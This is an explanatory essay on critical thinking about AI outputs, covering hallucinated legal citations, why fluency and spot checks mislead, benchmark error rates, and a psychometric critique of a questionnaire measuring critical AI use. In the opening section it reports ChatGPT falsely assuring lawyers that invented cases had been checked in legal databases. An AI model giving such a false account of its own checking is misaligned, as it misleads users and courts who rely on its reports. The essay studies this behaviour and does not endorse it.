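# Critical thinking about AI outputs: definitions, measurement and the link to appropriate reliance

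## Critical thinking, and what makes AI answers hard to judge

Critical thinking in AI use is reflective thinking about what to believe or do when using an AI system and its outputs. Psychologists and education researchers have started to treat it as a distinct trait that varies between people, and have built questionnaires and tests to measure it. They study it because people ask chatbots about law, health, money and software, get answers that are often right but sometimes badly wrong, and have to decide which to accept, check or reject. What people say they do with AI answers, what they are able to do, and how well they rely on AI in practice are separate matters, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

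A 2023 court case shows why AI answers can be hard to judge. Two lawyers in a suit against the airline Avianca filed a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had made up. The fake opinions had plausible names, quotations and citations to real courts. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it generated an assurance that they had been double-checked in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting. The judge fined both lawyers, as the philosopher P.D. Magnus recounts in *On trusting chatbots* (2025). The lawyers could have settled the matter by looking up a single citation in a law library, but not by asking the same chatbot again.

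By June 2026, a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations, up from roughly 200 a year earlier, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). The count doesn't measure how often models err, because more lawyers now use AI and more people are looking for fabricated citations. Most users also don't seem to check an answer's sources. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to its links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

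### How a language model produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. Given some text, the model computes how likely each possible next word is, adds one of the likely ones, and repeats the process to build up an answer. Further training on human feedback shifts the probabilities towards answers that people rate highly. No step in generating an answer checks it against the world, but the model often produces true statements because its training text contains many of them and learning them improves its predictions.

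Legal citations illustrate the consequence. They have a rigid form: two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation, a page and a year. If a real case appears often in the training text, its real citation is the most likely continuation. If the case appears rarely or never, the most likely continuation may still be something in the form of a citation, and the model makes up the details. Researchers call false content of this kind hallucination. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that do not exist, summarizes earlier findings that the rarer a concept is in the training data, the more likely a model is to make something up about it. It also cites work that traces hallucination to training procedures that encourage an answer even when the model is uncertain. Rare topics are common in medicine and law, where users turn to a chatbot because they lack the expertise to judge the reply.

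Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer, which ChatGPT could not do for the lawyers. Searching helps, but *New sources of inaccuracy* explains that it does not end the problem, because the model still writes its answer by predicting words, whatever pages it has retrieved.

### Why the usual signs of reliability fail

Magnus describes five ways people judge a claim from a stranger and argues that each works poorly on a chatbot. Readers consider the authority of the source, whether the writer sounds knowledgeable about the subject, and whether the claim is plausible. They also spot-check things they already know and look for agreement between several sources.

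Style is the clearest example of a cue that is less reliable in AI answers than in human ones. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so fluent jargon is decent evidence of a person's knowledge. It is much weaker evidence in a language model's answer, because the model can produce the jargon without the knowledge. Readers can still use plausibility to reject absurd answers, but it is a weak reason to accept the others, because facts and guesses appear in the same fluent tone.

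Spot checks also fail, because a chatbot can answer well on one topic and then wrongly on a related one. Magnus asked the ChatGPT of 2023 about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an obscure label from his own papers, and it returned no information. When he asked first about inductive risk, a well-known related topic, the answer could be fairly good. ChatGPT then answered the follow-up question about the thesis with several confident paragraphs. One version credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C.I. Lewis, although Popper and Lewis are not in its name. A reader who had tested the chatbot on inductive risk would have been inclined to trust this wrong answer. Comparing sources is also less useful with chatbots, because asking one chatbot twice, or two chatbots once each, adds little independence.

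Magnus also claims that a chatbot can never be an authority, because it has a model of discourse and no model of the world. This is the most contestable part of his case, because it is based on the systems of 2023, and he discusses a model trained only on records of the board game Othello that formed an internal representation of the board. His points about style and spot checks don't depend on this claim, since they concern what a reader can infer from the text.

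People assess a human argument by examining its premises, its evidence and the steps between them. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, point out that people largely cannot do the same with the process an AI system uses to reach its answer. Some systems display a chain of reasoning beside the answer, but that chain is also generated text and may not accurately record how the system produced the answer.

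One experiment suggests that a conversational style makes wrong AI answers more credible. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant, had each of them send it one prepared question, and arranged for the reply to be wrong. Participants who got a highly conversational reply found the information more credible than those who got a less conversational one, even for claims as extreme as ginger working better than chemotherapy against cancer, as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The experiment measured credibility ratings, and participants did not have to act on the advice.

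### How often leading models err

The accuracy of AI answers depends heavily on the question. For hard factual questions, the best current figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that covers business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

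That 4% is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis divides the wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, which includes partial answers and refusals. So when Argon failed to produce the right answer, it gave a wrong one about one time in 25, and otherwise declined or answered in part. The figure is not the share of its answers that are wrong. (Voss credits the low rate to a sister model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which the firm's own page lists at 11%.)

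A user would rather know how often a model is wrong, which can be calculated from the firm's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46 with 68% right, so it was wrong on about 22% of the questions. Carbon has a net score of 54, which together with its 11% hallucination rate implies that it was right on roughly 59% and wrong on 5%, and that it partially answered or declined the rest. Fable 5.1 therefore gave more right answers than Carbon but was also wrong more than four times as often. Both score far higher than the models of November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best scored only slightly above zero on an easier version of the test.

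Everyday requests produce fewer errors. OpenAI reported in 2025 that, on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on, 4.8% of answers from GPT-5's thinking mode had at least one major factual error, compared with 22.0% for the older o3. According to Aigazine's account of OpenAI's figures, the rate on another set of prompts was 7.3% for the same mode and 5.8% for the later GPT-5.2. These models are now old, but the difference between 4.8% and 7.3% for one model is a reason to be cautious about quoting any single error rate.

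AI answers to specialised questions are often wrong. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly 57% of the time. On questions about US federal court cases, a 2024 study found that models invented information at rates from 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2). Models have improved a great deal since, but *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that invented material was still appearing in prominent law firms' filings in April 2026.

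The errors that remain are probably harder to notice for a reader without background in the subject. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions on civic matters to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation around the sensitive topics. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes less obvious faults, such as an outdated figure given as current or a rule from one part of the UK presented as if it held in all four nations. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, likewise describes chatbots that get the facts right but fail on context and judgement. A reader who checks the individual facts in such an answer will not find the problem without knowing what is missing.

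Evidence from programming is mixed on whether newer models' errors are harder to catch. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on requests involving things that do not or cannot exist. The largest models added details typical of real documentation to their inventions, such as a version number or a quotation from a vendor's manual. But the three models that hallucinated least attached some warning to 29% of their hallucinations, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. The trend across all 17 was moderate and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Warnings can help readers who take them in. None of this work showed people old and new errors side by side and counted how many they caught, so the conclusion that newer errors are probably harder to catch is an inference from the kinds of error.

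### What critical thinking is

The idea of critical thinking is much older than chatbots. The philosopher of education Robert Ennis defined it as reasonable, reflective thinking focused on deciding what to believe or do. "Reasonable" sets a standard, since a person can think hard and still think badly. "Reflective" means that people examine their own reasons for a view. "Do" extends the definition to actions, such as the lawyers' decision about whether to sign a brief, which is a bigger step than finding a precedent plausible. Lau and colleagues built their AI-specific definition on Ennis's wording.

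Peter Facione's 1990 report for the American Philosophical Association is more detailed. He ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds, so they can reach agreement without meeting. His 46 experts settled on six core skills: interpretation, analysis, evaluation, inference, explanation and self-regulation (monitoring and correcting one's own thinking). They also described the dispositions of a good critical thinker, including inquisitiveness, open-mindedness, fairness and a willingness to reconsider. Most of the panel thought these dispositions were part of the meaning of critical thinking, but a minority wanted to use the term only for the skills.

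A skill is what a person can do, and a disposition is what a person tends to do. A pharmacist may be able to check a dose in a reference book but not do it on a busy afternoon, while someone else may check everything but do it badly. The lawyer who queried ChatGPT's cases had some inclination to check them and surely knew how to look up a precedent, but asked ChatGPT instead. Researchers can ask people about their dispositions in a questionnaire, but they have to set a task to learn about skill.

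### Why people settle for the surface

Dual-process theory, which Daniel Kahneman popularized, distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking, such as reading a familiar word, from slow, effortful analysis, such as multiplying 17 by 24 in one's head. People have to rely on fast thinking for most of the day.

Shelly Chaiken's 1980 heuristic-systematic model applies a similar distinction to persuasion. People can judge a message by simple cues, such as whether the speaker is likeable or sounds expert (heuristic processing), or work through its content (systematic processing). Systematic processing takes motivation and ability. In one of her experiments, students read a message with either two or six arguments from a likeable or an unlikeable communicator. Students who expected to discuss the topic later responded mainly to the number of arguments, while the others responded mainly to how likeable the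 communicator was.

Lau and colleagues suggest that Chaiken's model may explain uncritical AI use, with fluent language, an authoritative tone and a credible interface as the cues. This fits Magnus's point that style is a sensible cue, learned from other people, that misleads when applied to a machine. In later versions of the model, people also stop examining a message once they feel confident enough for their purpose, and a polished answer makes them confident sooner. The model is also a reason for some caution about the ginger experiment, because participants sent a prepared question and had nothing of their own at stake, which is when cues should matter most. A patient choosing a treatment might read more closely.

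Motivation alone will not be enough for that patient, though. A motivated and able reader can often find the flaw in a human argument from the text alone. But the text of an invented precedent may contain no flaw, so the reader has to check other sources.

### Terms for reading the studies

Suppose 200 people fill in a questionnaire about how often they check AI answers and then judge 20 chatbot answers, half of them false.

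**Correlation** measures how closely two sets of scores are related, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. If people who report more checking also tend to judge more answers correctly, the correlation is positive, say 0.3. This does not show that checking caused the better judgements, since well-educated people might both check more and judge better.

**Variance explained** is the share of the differences between people in one score that another score accounts for. With two measures, it is the square of their correlation, so a correlation of 0.3 explains 9% of the variance. The other 91% of the differences in judgement would be related to other things, so a real correlation can still be a poor predictor of any one person's judgement.

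A **factor** is an underlying dimension that researchers infer when responses to several questions rise and fall together. A questionnaire probably has two factors if people who say they open the cited sources also say they compare AI answers with other websites, but their responses about AI's effect on society follow a separate pattern.

**Reliability** is the consistency of a measure's results. A questionnaire is reliable over time if the same people take it again two weeks later and their scores rank them in much the same order.

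**Validity** is the extent to which a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. Criterion validity matters most here. A score has it if it predicts the behaviour or result it should predict, such as rejecting the ten false answers while accepting the ten true ones. A questionnaire can be highly reliable without criterion validity, because people who overstate their checking in March may overstate it by just as much in April.

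## Definitions of critical thinking in AI use

Lau and colleagues adapted Ennis's definition to AI as reflective thinking about what to believe or do with AI systems and their outputs. They left out his word "reasonable", so their definition sets no standard for how good the thinking has to be. They probably did not mean to lower the standard, since they say elsewhere that the aim is to form reasonable, well-grounded judgements.

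They also describe critical thinking in AI use as a disposition to check what AI systems produce, to try to understand the systems, and to reflect on the consequences of relying on them.

### The three parts

Lau and colleagues divide critical thinking in AI use into reflective judgement, verification and epistemic motivation.

Lau and colleagues take the term reflective judgement from Patricia King and Karen Kitchener, who studied how people reason about problems with no clear single answer. Reflective judgement means recognizing that a claim is uncertain and justifying a conclusion by weighing evidence, alternatives and context. Lau and colleagues add thinking about the consequences of accepting an answer, including ethical and social ones. For example, a manager who asks a chatbot whether to close a branch office would show reflective judgement by asking what the answer leaves out and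 who would be worse off if the branch closed. The corresponding facet in their final questionnaire, called reflection, covers only ethical and social effects.

Verification is what people do to assess whether an AI output is accurate and its sources are good, such as comparing it with other sources, asking an expert or looking up the references. Lau and colleagues do not think verification always takes effort. With practice, checking can become a habit, and people can use a search engine or even another AI tool to do part of it.

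Epistemic motivation is the willingness to put effort into forming accurate beliefs instead of settling for a quick judgement. With AI, this means wanting to learn how developers train models, what information the models draw on and which tasks they are likely to fail at. Lau and colleagues include it because they expect understanding to guide the other two parts of their definition. For example, a user who has learned that chatbots invent details about obscure court cases knows which citations to check first. This part of the definition covers only the desire to understand AI, not how well a user understands it.

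### The argument for a separate construct

Psychologists already have tests of general critical thinking, but Lau and colleagues argue that critical thinking about AI needs its own construct (a trait that researchers define in order to measure it). They claim that critical thinking depends on the domain in which people use it, and that readers cannot inspect the premises, evidence and inferences behind an AI output as they could in a human argument. They conclude that judging an AI output requires skills that analysing arguments does not, above all verification and a sense of when to trust the system.

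Lau and colleagues took their definition of critical thinking from Ennis, but they cite John McPeck, a philosopher of education who disagreed with Ennis, on whether critical thinking depends on the domain. Ennis, a "generalist" in the labels Davies reports, saw critical thinking as a general skill. McPeck, a "specifist", argued that thinking is always about some subject, so there is no general thinking skill to teach. In *The Evaluation of Critical Thinking Programs*, he wrote that knowledge of the field is the major ingredient of critical thinking and that so-called general reasoning skills have little to do with it.

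The entry on the topic in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Critical Thinking*, separates three versions of the claim:

- The conceptual version holds that every critical thinking ability belongs to some subject as a matter of logic. This is too strong. If a chatbot reasons that everyone with a certain disease has a fever, that the user has a fever, and that the user therefore has the disease, a reader can spot the mistake without medical training.
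- The epistemological version holds that the standards of good thinking differ between fields. This is partly true. The rules for solving a differential equation are no help in deciding whether a painting is a genuine Picasso, but some principles, such as testing a hypothesis by its consequences, apply in many fields.
- The empirical version holds that people who think critically in one area will not necessarily do so in another.

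Lau and colleagues need only the two weaker versions, but McPeck's view still fits their argument poorly. AI is not a subject in his sense. People ask chatbots about tax, drug doses and Roman history, and on his view they need to know each subject to judge the answers. Someone who followed McPeck strictly would expect a single score for critical thinking about AI to be of little use, just as one for books would be. Lau and colleagues are also trying to measure a disposition, and McPeck did not extend his strongest claim to dispositions. He regarded the disposition to suspend judgement as general.

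A person's critical thinking when using AI may differ from their critical thinking in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can be open-minded about science and closed-minded about religion. Someone could likewise question everything in a newspaper and accept whatever a chatbot produces, though how often this happens is an empirical question. In one of Lau and colleagues' samples, scores for critical thinking in AI use correlated at .70 with a general critical thinking disposition, so the two measures shared about half their variance. This overlap is large, but it leaves room for people who are careful in one setting and careless in the other.

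AI outputs are not the only claims people have to judge without seeing the reasoning behind them. Patients cannot see how a doctor arrived at a diagnosis, and reference books often state facts without any argument. Critical thinking has long included judging and verifying such claims, which takes more than analysing arguments. In 1962 Ennis listed the ability to judge whether a statement by an alleged authority is acceptable, and 24 of the 76 items in one version of the Cornell Critical Thinking Test concern the credibility of statements. Lau and colleagues adapted their item on checking the sources of AI information from a general questionnaire item on checking the sources of any information.

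The claim about opacity also rests on a confusion between the process that produced an answer and the reasons given in it. If a chatbot writes out a proof, a reader with enough mathematics can check each line without knowing anything about the model, just as a teacher can mark a proof without knowing how the pupil thought of it. A bare statement that a court ruled a certain way in 1987 gives the reader no steps to check. Opacity is therefore a serious obstacle to checking unsupported factual claims and a much smaller one to checking worked arguments.

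I think the best case for treating critical thinking about AI outputs as a separate construct comes from the cues people use when they can't inspect the reasoning behind those outputs.

A patient who cannot follow a doctor's reasoning can still consider the doctor's qualifications, record and what the doctor stands to lose by being wrong. With a chatbot, these signs of reliability are weaker or missing, and Magnus argues that fluent writing and a good answer on a related topic are also poor guides to whether an answer can be trusted. Habits that work well with human sources can therefore mislead people when they use AI. This is a modest form of the claim that standards differ between fields.

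This supports treating critical thinking in AI use as a specialized application of critical thinking, a phrase close to one Lau and colleagues use, rather than a new kind of thinking. The application needs its own measure only if scores on that measure predict good judgement better than general critical thinking, knowledge of AI and knowledge of the subject do. Lau and colleagues' studies cannot settle this because they did not measure participants' AI literacy or knowledge of the topics.

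### Rival definitions and the boundary with AI literacy

Cong-Lem divides critical thinking differently in *Exploring Human–AI Distributed Critical Thinking (HADCT)*, which develops a questionnaire called CrTAI for Vietnamese university students of English. Its three parts are analytical reasoning, source verification and metacognitive self-regulation. Analytical reasoning includes noticing logical inconsistencies in an AI answer. Metacognitive self-regulation here means noticing how much one relies on AI and adjusting, as when a student realizes that she has accepted five suggestions in a row without reading them properly, and slows down.

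Only source verification appears in both Cong-Lem's list and Lau and colleagues' list. Analysing the reasoning in AI answers is central to Cong-Lem's list, but Lau and colleagues consider that reasoning largely inaccessible to users. Cong-Lem's list has no separate part for understanding AI or for its social effects. Its three parts are also hard to distinguish in practice, as they correlated at .81 to .83 among 100 students. A second questionnaire by Cong-Lem has four parts, including analytical skills and logical reasoning. Factor analysis can only group the questions researchers chose to ask, so different questions will tend to produce different parts.

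Cong-Lem also proposes that critical thinking with AI is distributed between the person and the system. He describes a student and a chatbot building an understanding together over several exchanges, in what he calls a "third space". This is a fair description of some uses, such as when a student tests an essay's argument by asking a chatbot for objections and then answering them. But his evidence comes from individual students' self-reports, including whether they compare sources and reflect on their reliance. Those reports are just as consistent with the ordinary view that the person does the critical thinking and AI supplies material for it. The ordinary view is also easier to use in studying reliance, because researchers have to separate the person's judgement from the AI's answer to find out whether the person was right to accept it.

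Some researchers treat the evaluation of AI outputs as one part of AI literacy, the knowledge and competences needed to use, evaluate and understand AI. *L2 writers' critical AI literacy in AI-assisted academic writing* (Yao and Fan, 2026), a study of 420 university students writing in a second language, divides "critical AI literacy" into five parts: understanding AI, using it ethically, having strategies for applying it, evaluating its outputs, and monitoring one's own engagement. A student could be good at prompting a chatbot for vocabulary but bad at noticing when it changes the meaning of a sentence, and both skills would count towards her literacy.

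The most influential definition of AI literacy comes from Long and Magerko's *What is AI Literacy?* (2020), which predates ChatGPT. They reviewed 150 documents and defined AI literacy as a set of competencies that enable people to critically evaluate AI technologies, communicate and collaborate effectively with AI, and use it as a tool. They list 17 competencies, from recognizing whether a device uses AI to understanding how sensors work. The competency closest to judging answers is knowing which kinds of problems AI handles well and using that knowledge to decide when to rely on human skills instead. None of the 17 is the ability to check a particular output, so a person could have them all and still fail to notice invented cases in a legal brief written with AI.

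| Definition | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | Checking outputs, wanting to understand AI, reflecting on consequences | Actual knowledge of AI, skill in using it |
| Cong-Lem (CrTAI) | Analysing AI reasoning, checking sources, monitoring one's own reliance | Understanding AI, social effects |
| Yao and Fan | Understanding AI, ethical use, strategies, evaluating outputs, self-monitoring | Uses of AI outside academic writing |
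| Long and Magerko | Recognizing AI, how it works, its strengths and weaknesses, ethical issues | Checking a particular output, monitoring one's own reliance |

None of the four has a separate part for knowledge of the subject in question, which McPeck thought was the main ingredient.

Lau and colleagues distinguish their construct from AI literacy because literacy frameworks assess knowledge about AI and do not directly measure how people evaluate its outputs. This description fits Long and Magerko's list but is less accurate for later frameworks. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) describes two later frameworks that include evaluation, and counts skill in verifying AI outputs among the conditions for using them well. The clearer distinction is that AI literacy is mostly about competence, or what people know and can do, while Lau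 and colleagues' construct is about disposition, or what people tend to do when AI gives them an answer.

### Hard cases

A good definition should give sensible results for people who do not fit the usual picture of a careful user.

Someone who looks up everything a chatbot tells them, including that Paris is the capital of France, would get a very high verification score. But applying the same routine to every answer takes little reflection, and the Stanford entry does not count following an algorithm or endlessly suspending judgement as critical thinking. If no check ever satisfies them, they will avoid accepting wrong answers but will also never use the right ones.

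Compare him with a journalist who has tested a transcription tool on many recordings and now accepts its output for her private notes. Suppose the tool makes one mistake in 1,000 passages, checking a passage takes two minutes, and a mistake in her notes loses her ten minutes. Checking all 1,000 passages would take 2,000 minutes and save ten. If she were quoting a politician in print, a single mistake could do far more harm, and checking would make sense. She did her critical thinking when she tested the tool and decided what to use it for, but a questionnaire about how often she checks would not measure that.

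An accountant may notice at once, without opening another source, that a chatbot has used last year's tax threshold. When Lau and colleagues asked participants in their fact-checking study how they had verified statements, ten gave answers of this kind, such as their own memory, and the researchers did not count them as verification. Excluding such answers is defensible when counting checks, since people's memories are sometimes wrong, but it would be a poor way to decide who thinks critically. For McPeck, the accountant's knowledge of tax would be the main thing that makes her a critical thinker about tax. Her recognition may be too fast to count as reflection, but her decision to reject the answer is reasonable.

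An engineer who can explain in detail how language models work but never checks their answers is harder to classify. She has much of what Long and Magerko call AI literacy. Lau and colleagues' total score is the average of motivation, reflection and verification, so she would still get 3.7 out of 5 with the highest marks for the first two and the lowest for verification. Her knowledge partly replaces checking if she uses chatbots only for tasks that she has good reason to think they do well, but it makes no difference to what she does if she copies legal citations from them into a brief.

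People who refuse to use AI are hard to classify under any definition that starts from AI outputs. In a study of undergraduate writers, Hossain found that about 13% declined AI on ethical grounds. Some of them may have thought carefully about what to do, which is all that Ennis's definition requires, while others may have refused out of dogma, which it excludes. Asking how they check AI answers cannot distinguish the two groups, because neither has answers to check. Hossain found a related problem among students who did use AI, where the most deliberate users scored lowest on measures of writing outcomes. He attributes this to the questions, which asked what students had achieved with AI's help and so gave low scores to those who chose to use it less.

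Ennis's full definition covers all these cases because what counts as reasonable depends on the tool, the stakes and what the person already knows. Lau and colleagues' three-part score does not adjust for these factors, and more reported checking always raises the score.

### Whether social and environmental effects belong

Lau and colleagues' questionnaire also has items on whether people think about AI's effects on the environment and society. The amount of electricity a chatbot used doesn't affect whether its answer about a drug dose is correct, so thinking about it doesn't help a person decide whether to believe the answer.

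The argument for including such effects depends on the word "do" in the definition. Using AI is an action, and a person deciding whether to use it for a task can reasonably consider how doing so might harm other people. Lau and colleagues point out that AI systems can perpetuate biases, widen economic inequality and harm the environment, and that people can use them to manipulate others. Some critics of traditional critical thinking make a similar but broader argument. The education scholar Kal Alston, quoted in the Stanford entry, argued that critical thinking confined to the surface of arguments lacks ethical depth.

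Most accounts of critical thinking keep it separate from moral concern. John Dewey, the philosopher who brought the idea into education, treated reflective thinking as an intellectual goal and social cooperation as a moral one. Ennis came to think that critical thinkers should also care about the dignity and worth of every person, and warned that teaching critical thinking without this concern could be dangerous. But he called the concern a "correlative" disposition, meaning it should accompany critical thinking without being part of it. Keeping the two apart is also useful in measurement, because if a combined score includes concern about the environment, two people can get the same score even though one is much better at judging answers.

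The two sides are easier to reconcile for some effects of AI than for others. Environmental harm is relevant to whether to use AI at all but hardly ever to whether a particular answer is right, while bias is relevant to both. If a chatbot's advice on heart attacks describes only the symptoms typical of men, it is unfair to women and also incomplete as medical advice, so a reader who looks for bias is also judging the quality of the answer. Yet when Lau and colleagues shortened their questionnaire, they kept the item about the environment and removed one about wondering whether AI responses are biased, because it did not group with the questions it was meant to accompany.

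## Measuring it by questionnaire

Lau and colleagues published the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale in May 2026 with data from 1,341 people. It is the best-tested questionnaire for this trait so far. People rate each statement, or item, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Lau and colleagues cut the questionnaire from 90 items to 13 in four rounds, and dropped the item on bias in the last round. The meaning of a high score depends a good deal on the 77 items they left out.

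### From 90 items to 13

The team started with 18 items for each of five dimensions: verification, scepticism, openness, motivation and reflection. They adapted most of them from three questionnaires about critical thinking in general. For example, they changed a statement about considering the wider implications of a decision to one about the broader consequences of using AI outputs. They wrote new items on topics for which the older questionnaires had nothing suitable, such as privacy and the environmental impact of AI. Three of the senior authors then chose 30 items, about six per dimension, so the expert review at this stage was internal.

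The next step was to test whether ordinary readers could tell what each item was about. Over four rounds, 24 students and recent graduates in Singapore sorted the items into the five dimensions. An item passed if at least 72% of the judges put it in the intended dimension and that dimension led the most popular wrong one by at least 51 percentage points. Five people judged the last round, so at least four had to place an item correctly for it to pass (80%, a lead of at least 60 points).

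In the first round, 16 of the 30 items failed. The team reworded items between rounds and gave the judges descriptions of the dimensions. By the last round, only three items failed. The team removed those three, and the judges placed the remaining 27 correctly 96% of the time on average.

The sorting task showed that readers could tell the five dimensions apart, but not whether the dimensions vary separately in people. For example, people who are sceptical of AI may nearly always be the ones who check its output. To find out, the team had 270 US adults rate themselves on the 27 items and ran an exploratory factor analysis, which looks for factors without specifying them in advance.

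The five dimensions did not reappear in the factor analysis. A comparison with random data suggested four factors, but the team settled on three because the fourth had only two items, both from the openness dimension and both weakly tied to the factor. They also cited a fit statistic, the BIC, in support, but the values they print (.973 for three factors and .958 for four) favour four by their own rule that lower is better. This may be a misprint, and the weakness of the fourth factor is reason enough to drop it.

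The researchers then removed items that had little in common with the rest of their group or belonged to two groups, and found that a set of 17 items fitted best. They cut four more by judgement. Two of these, one on whether AI information is up to date and one on staying sceptical until it proves accurate, were related to more than one factor. The other two were the item on bias and one on looking at a question in more than one way, which had also grouped with the wrong factor.

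### The facets and their reliability

The table paraphrases some of the 13 remaining items and gives two kinds of reliability. Internal consistency is how closely people's answers to the items in a set agree, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. The retest figures are correlations between the same people's scores on two occasions.

| Facet | Items | Examples | Internal consistency (N = 376; N = 290) | Retest (one week; two weeks) |
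|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 5 | Looking at an AI answer's sources before relying on it; consulting other sources or experts | .89; .90 | .75; .66 |
| Motivation | 4 | Trying to find out how AI creates its answers, or why its answers differ | .90; .91 | .63; .63 |
| Reflection | 4 | Thinking about AI's effect on the environment, or about who gains or suffers from what it says | .80; .87 | .70; .61 |
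| Total | 13 | | .88; .92 | .70; .65 |

Internal consistency is high, partly because some items nearly paraphrase each other. For example, three of the five verification items concern checking whether AI content is reliable, accurate or correct.

The team then tested the three-facet structure on two further samples of US adults, of 376 and 290 people. This time they used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify beforehand which items belong to which factor and check how well that structure reproduces the correlations in the data. The structure fit well in both samples. In the larger one, verification correlated with motivation at .48 and with reflection at .49, and motivation correlated with reflection at .45, so any two facets shared between a fifth and a quarter of their variance. People who report a lot of checking are somewhat more likely to report thinking about the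 ethics of AI, but many report one without the other.

Adding the three facets into one total rests on Lau and colleagues' theory of what critical thinking in AI use includes, and their data neither support nor contradict doing so. They fitted a model with a single overall trait behind the facets, linked to verification at .73, to motivation at .66 and to reflection at .68. Multiplying these links in pairs gives .48, .50 and .45, almost exactly the correlations between the facets. But a model with three adjustable links will nearly always match three correlations. The researchers note that the fit had to be identical to that of the model without an overall trait.

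### What the total hides

To score the scale, a researcher averages the items in each facet and then averages the three facets. Suppose a hospital gives the scale to two teams. The nurses average 4.2 on verification, 3.0 on motivation and 2.4 on reflection, so their overall score is (4.2 + 3.0 + 2.4) / 3 = 3.2. The pharmacists average 3.2 on every facet, so their overall score is also 3.2.

The nurses report far more checking, and the pharmacists report thinking more about AI's effects on society. If the hospital wants to know which team is more likely to catch a wrong dose, the verification score is more relevant, and the teams differ on it by a full point, which can't be seen in the total. In Lau and colleagues' own fact-checking task, the verification score alone predicted accuracy slightly better than the total did. Totals can also mislead about training. A course that raised reflection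 by half a point and lowered verification by half a point would appear to have had no effect.

### Stability over time

The retests used younger people than the rest of the research. The one-week group had 92 university students in Singapore, and the two-week group had 122 people, most of them Singaporean, with an average age of 24. Because the groups differed, the fall from .70 to .65 may have nothing to do with the extra week.

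The team adopted thresholds that class values between .50 and .75 as moderate, but they described the scale's stability as good in their discussion. A correlation of .65 is adequate for comparing groups but leaves a lot of noise in any one person's score. If scores are equally spread both times, the typical change between them is √(2 × (1 − .65)) = 0.84 standard deviations (the usual measure of how far scores lie from the average). About a third of people's scores would change by more than that in two weeks without any training.

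Lau and colleagues suggest that teachers might use the scale to find students who need support, but they note that nobody has yet established how well it predicts behaviour in applied settings. The retest figures are a reason not to identify these students from a single sitting.

### What the scale is related to

Researchers test a new questionnaire partly by checking whether its scores correlate with measures of related traits and not with measures of unrelated ones. The strongest correlation was .70, with general critical thinking disposition, which the team measured using Edward Sosu's 11-item questionnaire. People who described themselves as critical thinkers in general also tended to say they think critically about AI.

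Need for cognition, the enjoyment of hard thinking for its own sake, correlated at .36 with self-reported careful AI use. The two share about 13% of their variance, so they are related but far from the same thing.

Scores correlated only weakly (.20) with actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's own view and to change one's mind. This openness matters for AI use because checking an answer does little good if a person won't give up a belief that the check contradicts. The team argues that openness is necessary but not sufficient for verification, which would explain a modest correlation. Removing the openness items probably also lowered the correlation. Scores had no reliable relation to a short test of cognitive reflection.

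Openness to experience correlated with the scale at .21 and .24 in two samples, as the team had predicted from research on general critical thinking. Extraversion correlated at .21 in both, which they had not predicted. They suggest that outgoing people more readily ask human experts about AI and its answers. But only one of the 13 items mentions experts. That item belongs to verification, which correlated less strongly with extraversion (.11 and .14) than motivation did (.21 and .22). A simpler possibility is that extraverts describe themselves as keen on many things, including learning how AI works. Conscientiousness was essentially unrelated to the scale, which is surprising because the scale includes routine checking.

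Social desirability, the tendency to present oneself favorably, correlated at .01 with the scores. The team measured it with true-or-false statements that describe implausibly good behavior, such as never having intensely disliked anyone. They conclude that a wish to look thoughtful is unlikely to have inflated the scores. The result is evidence against general self-flattery, but it doesn't rule out honest mistakes. Someone who admits to disliking people may still overestimate how often she opens a chatbot's links.

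### Weaknesses in the items

Agreement raises the score on all 13 items. Some people tend to agree with statements whatever they are about, and anyone who ticks "agree" on every item scores 4.0 out of 5, which looks like strong critical thinking. Lau and colleagues do not list this as a limitation. Their attention checks would catch people who don't read the questions, but not people who read them and agree too easily.

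Their data offer an indirect test. If easy agreement strongly affected scores, the scale should correlate with other questionnaires on which agreement raises the score, even those on unrelated subjects. In the sample of 376, its correlation with a questionnaire on dependency on AI was −.01, which suggests little effect. But in the sample of 290, it correlated at .19 with the same questionnaire and at .28 with one on emotional attachment to AI. The evidence is mixed, and other differences between the samples could also explain why the correlations differ.

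The usual remedy is to reverse some items, so that agreeing with a statement like "I rarely check AI answers" lowers the score. But reversed items can make a scale less consistent. In *Examining Computer-Science Students' Metacognitive Beliefs and Reported Practices in Verifying AI-Generated Code*, a two-item measure of preference for quick results had an internal consistency of .815, which fell to .043 when the researchers included a reversed third item, so they left it out. The drop may mean that people misread the reversed item, or that the other two correlated partly because their wording was similar.

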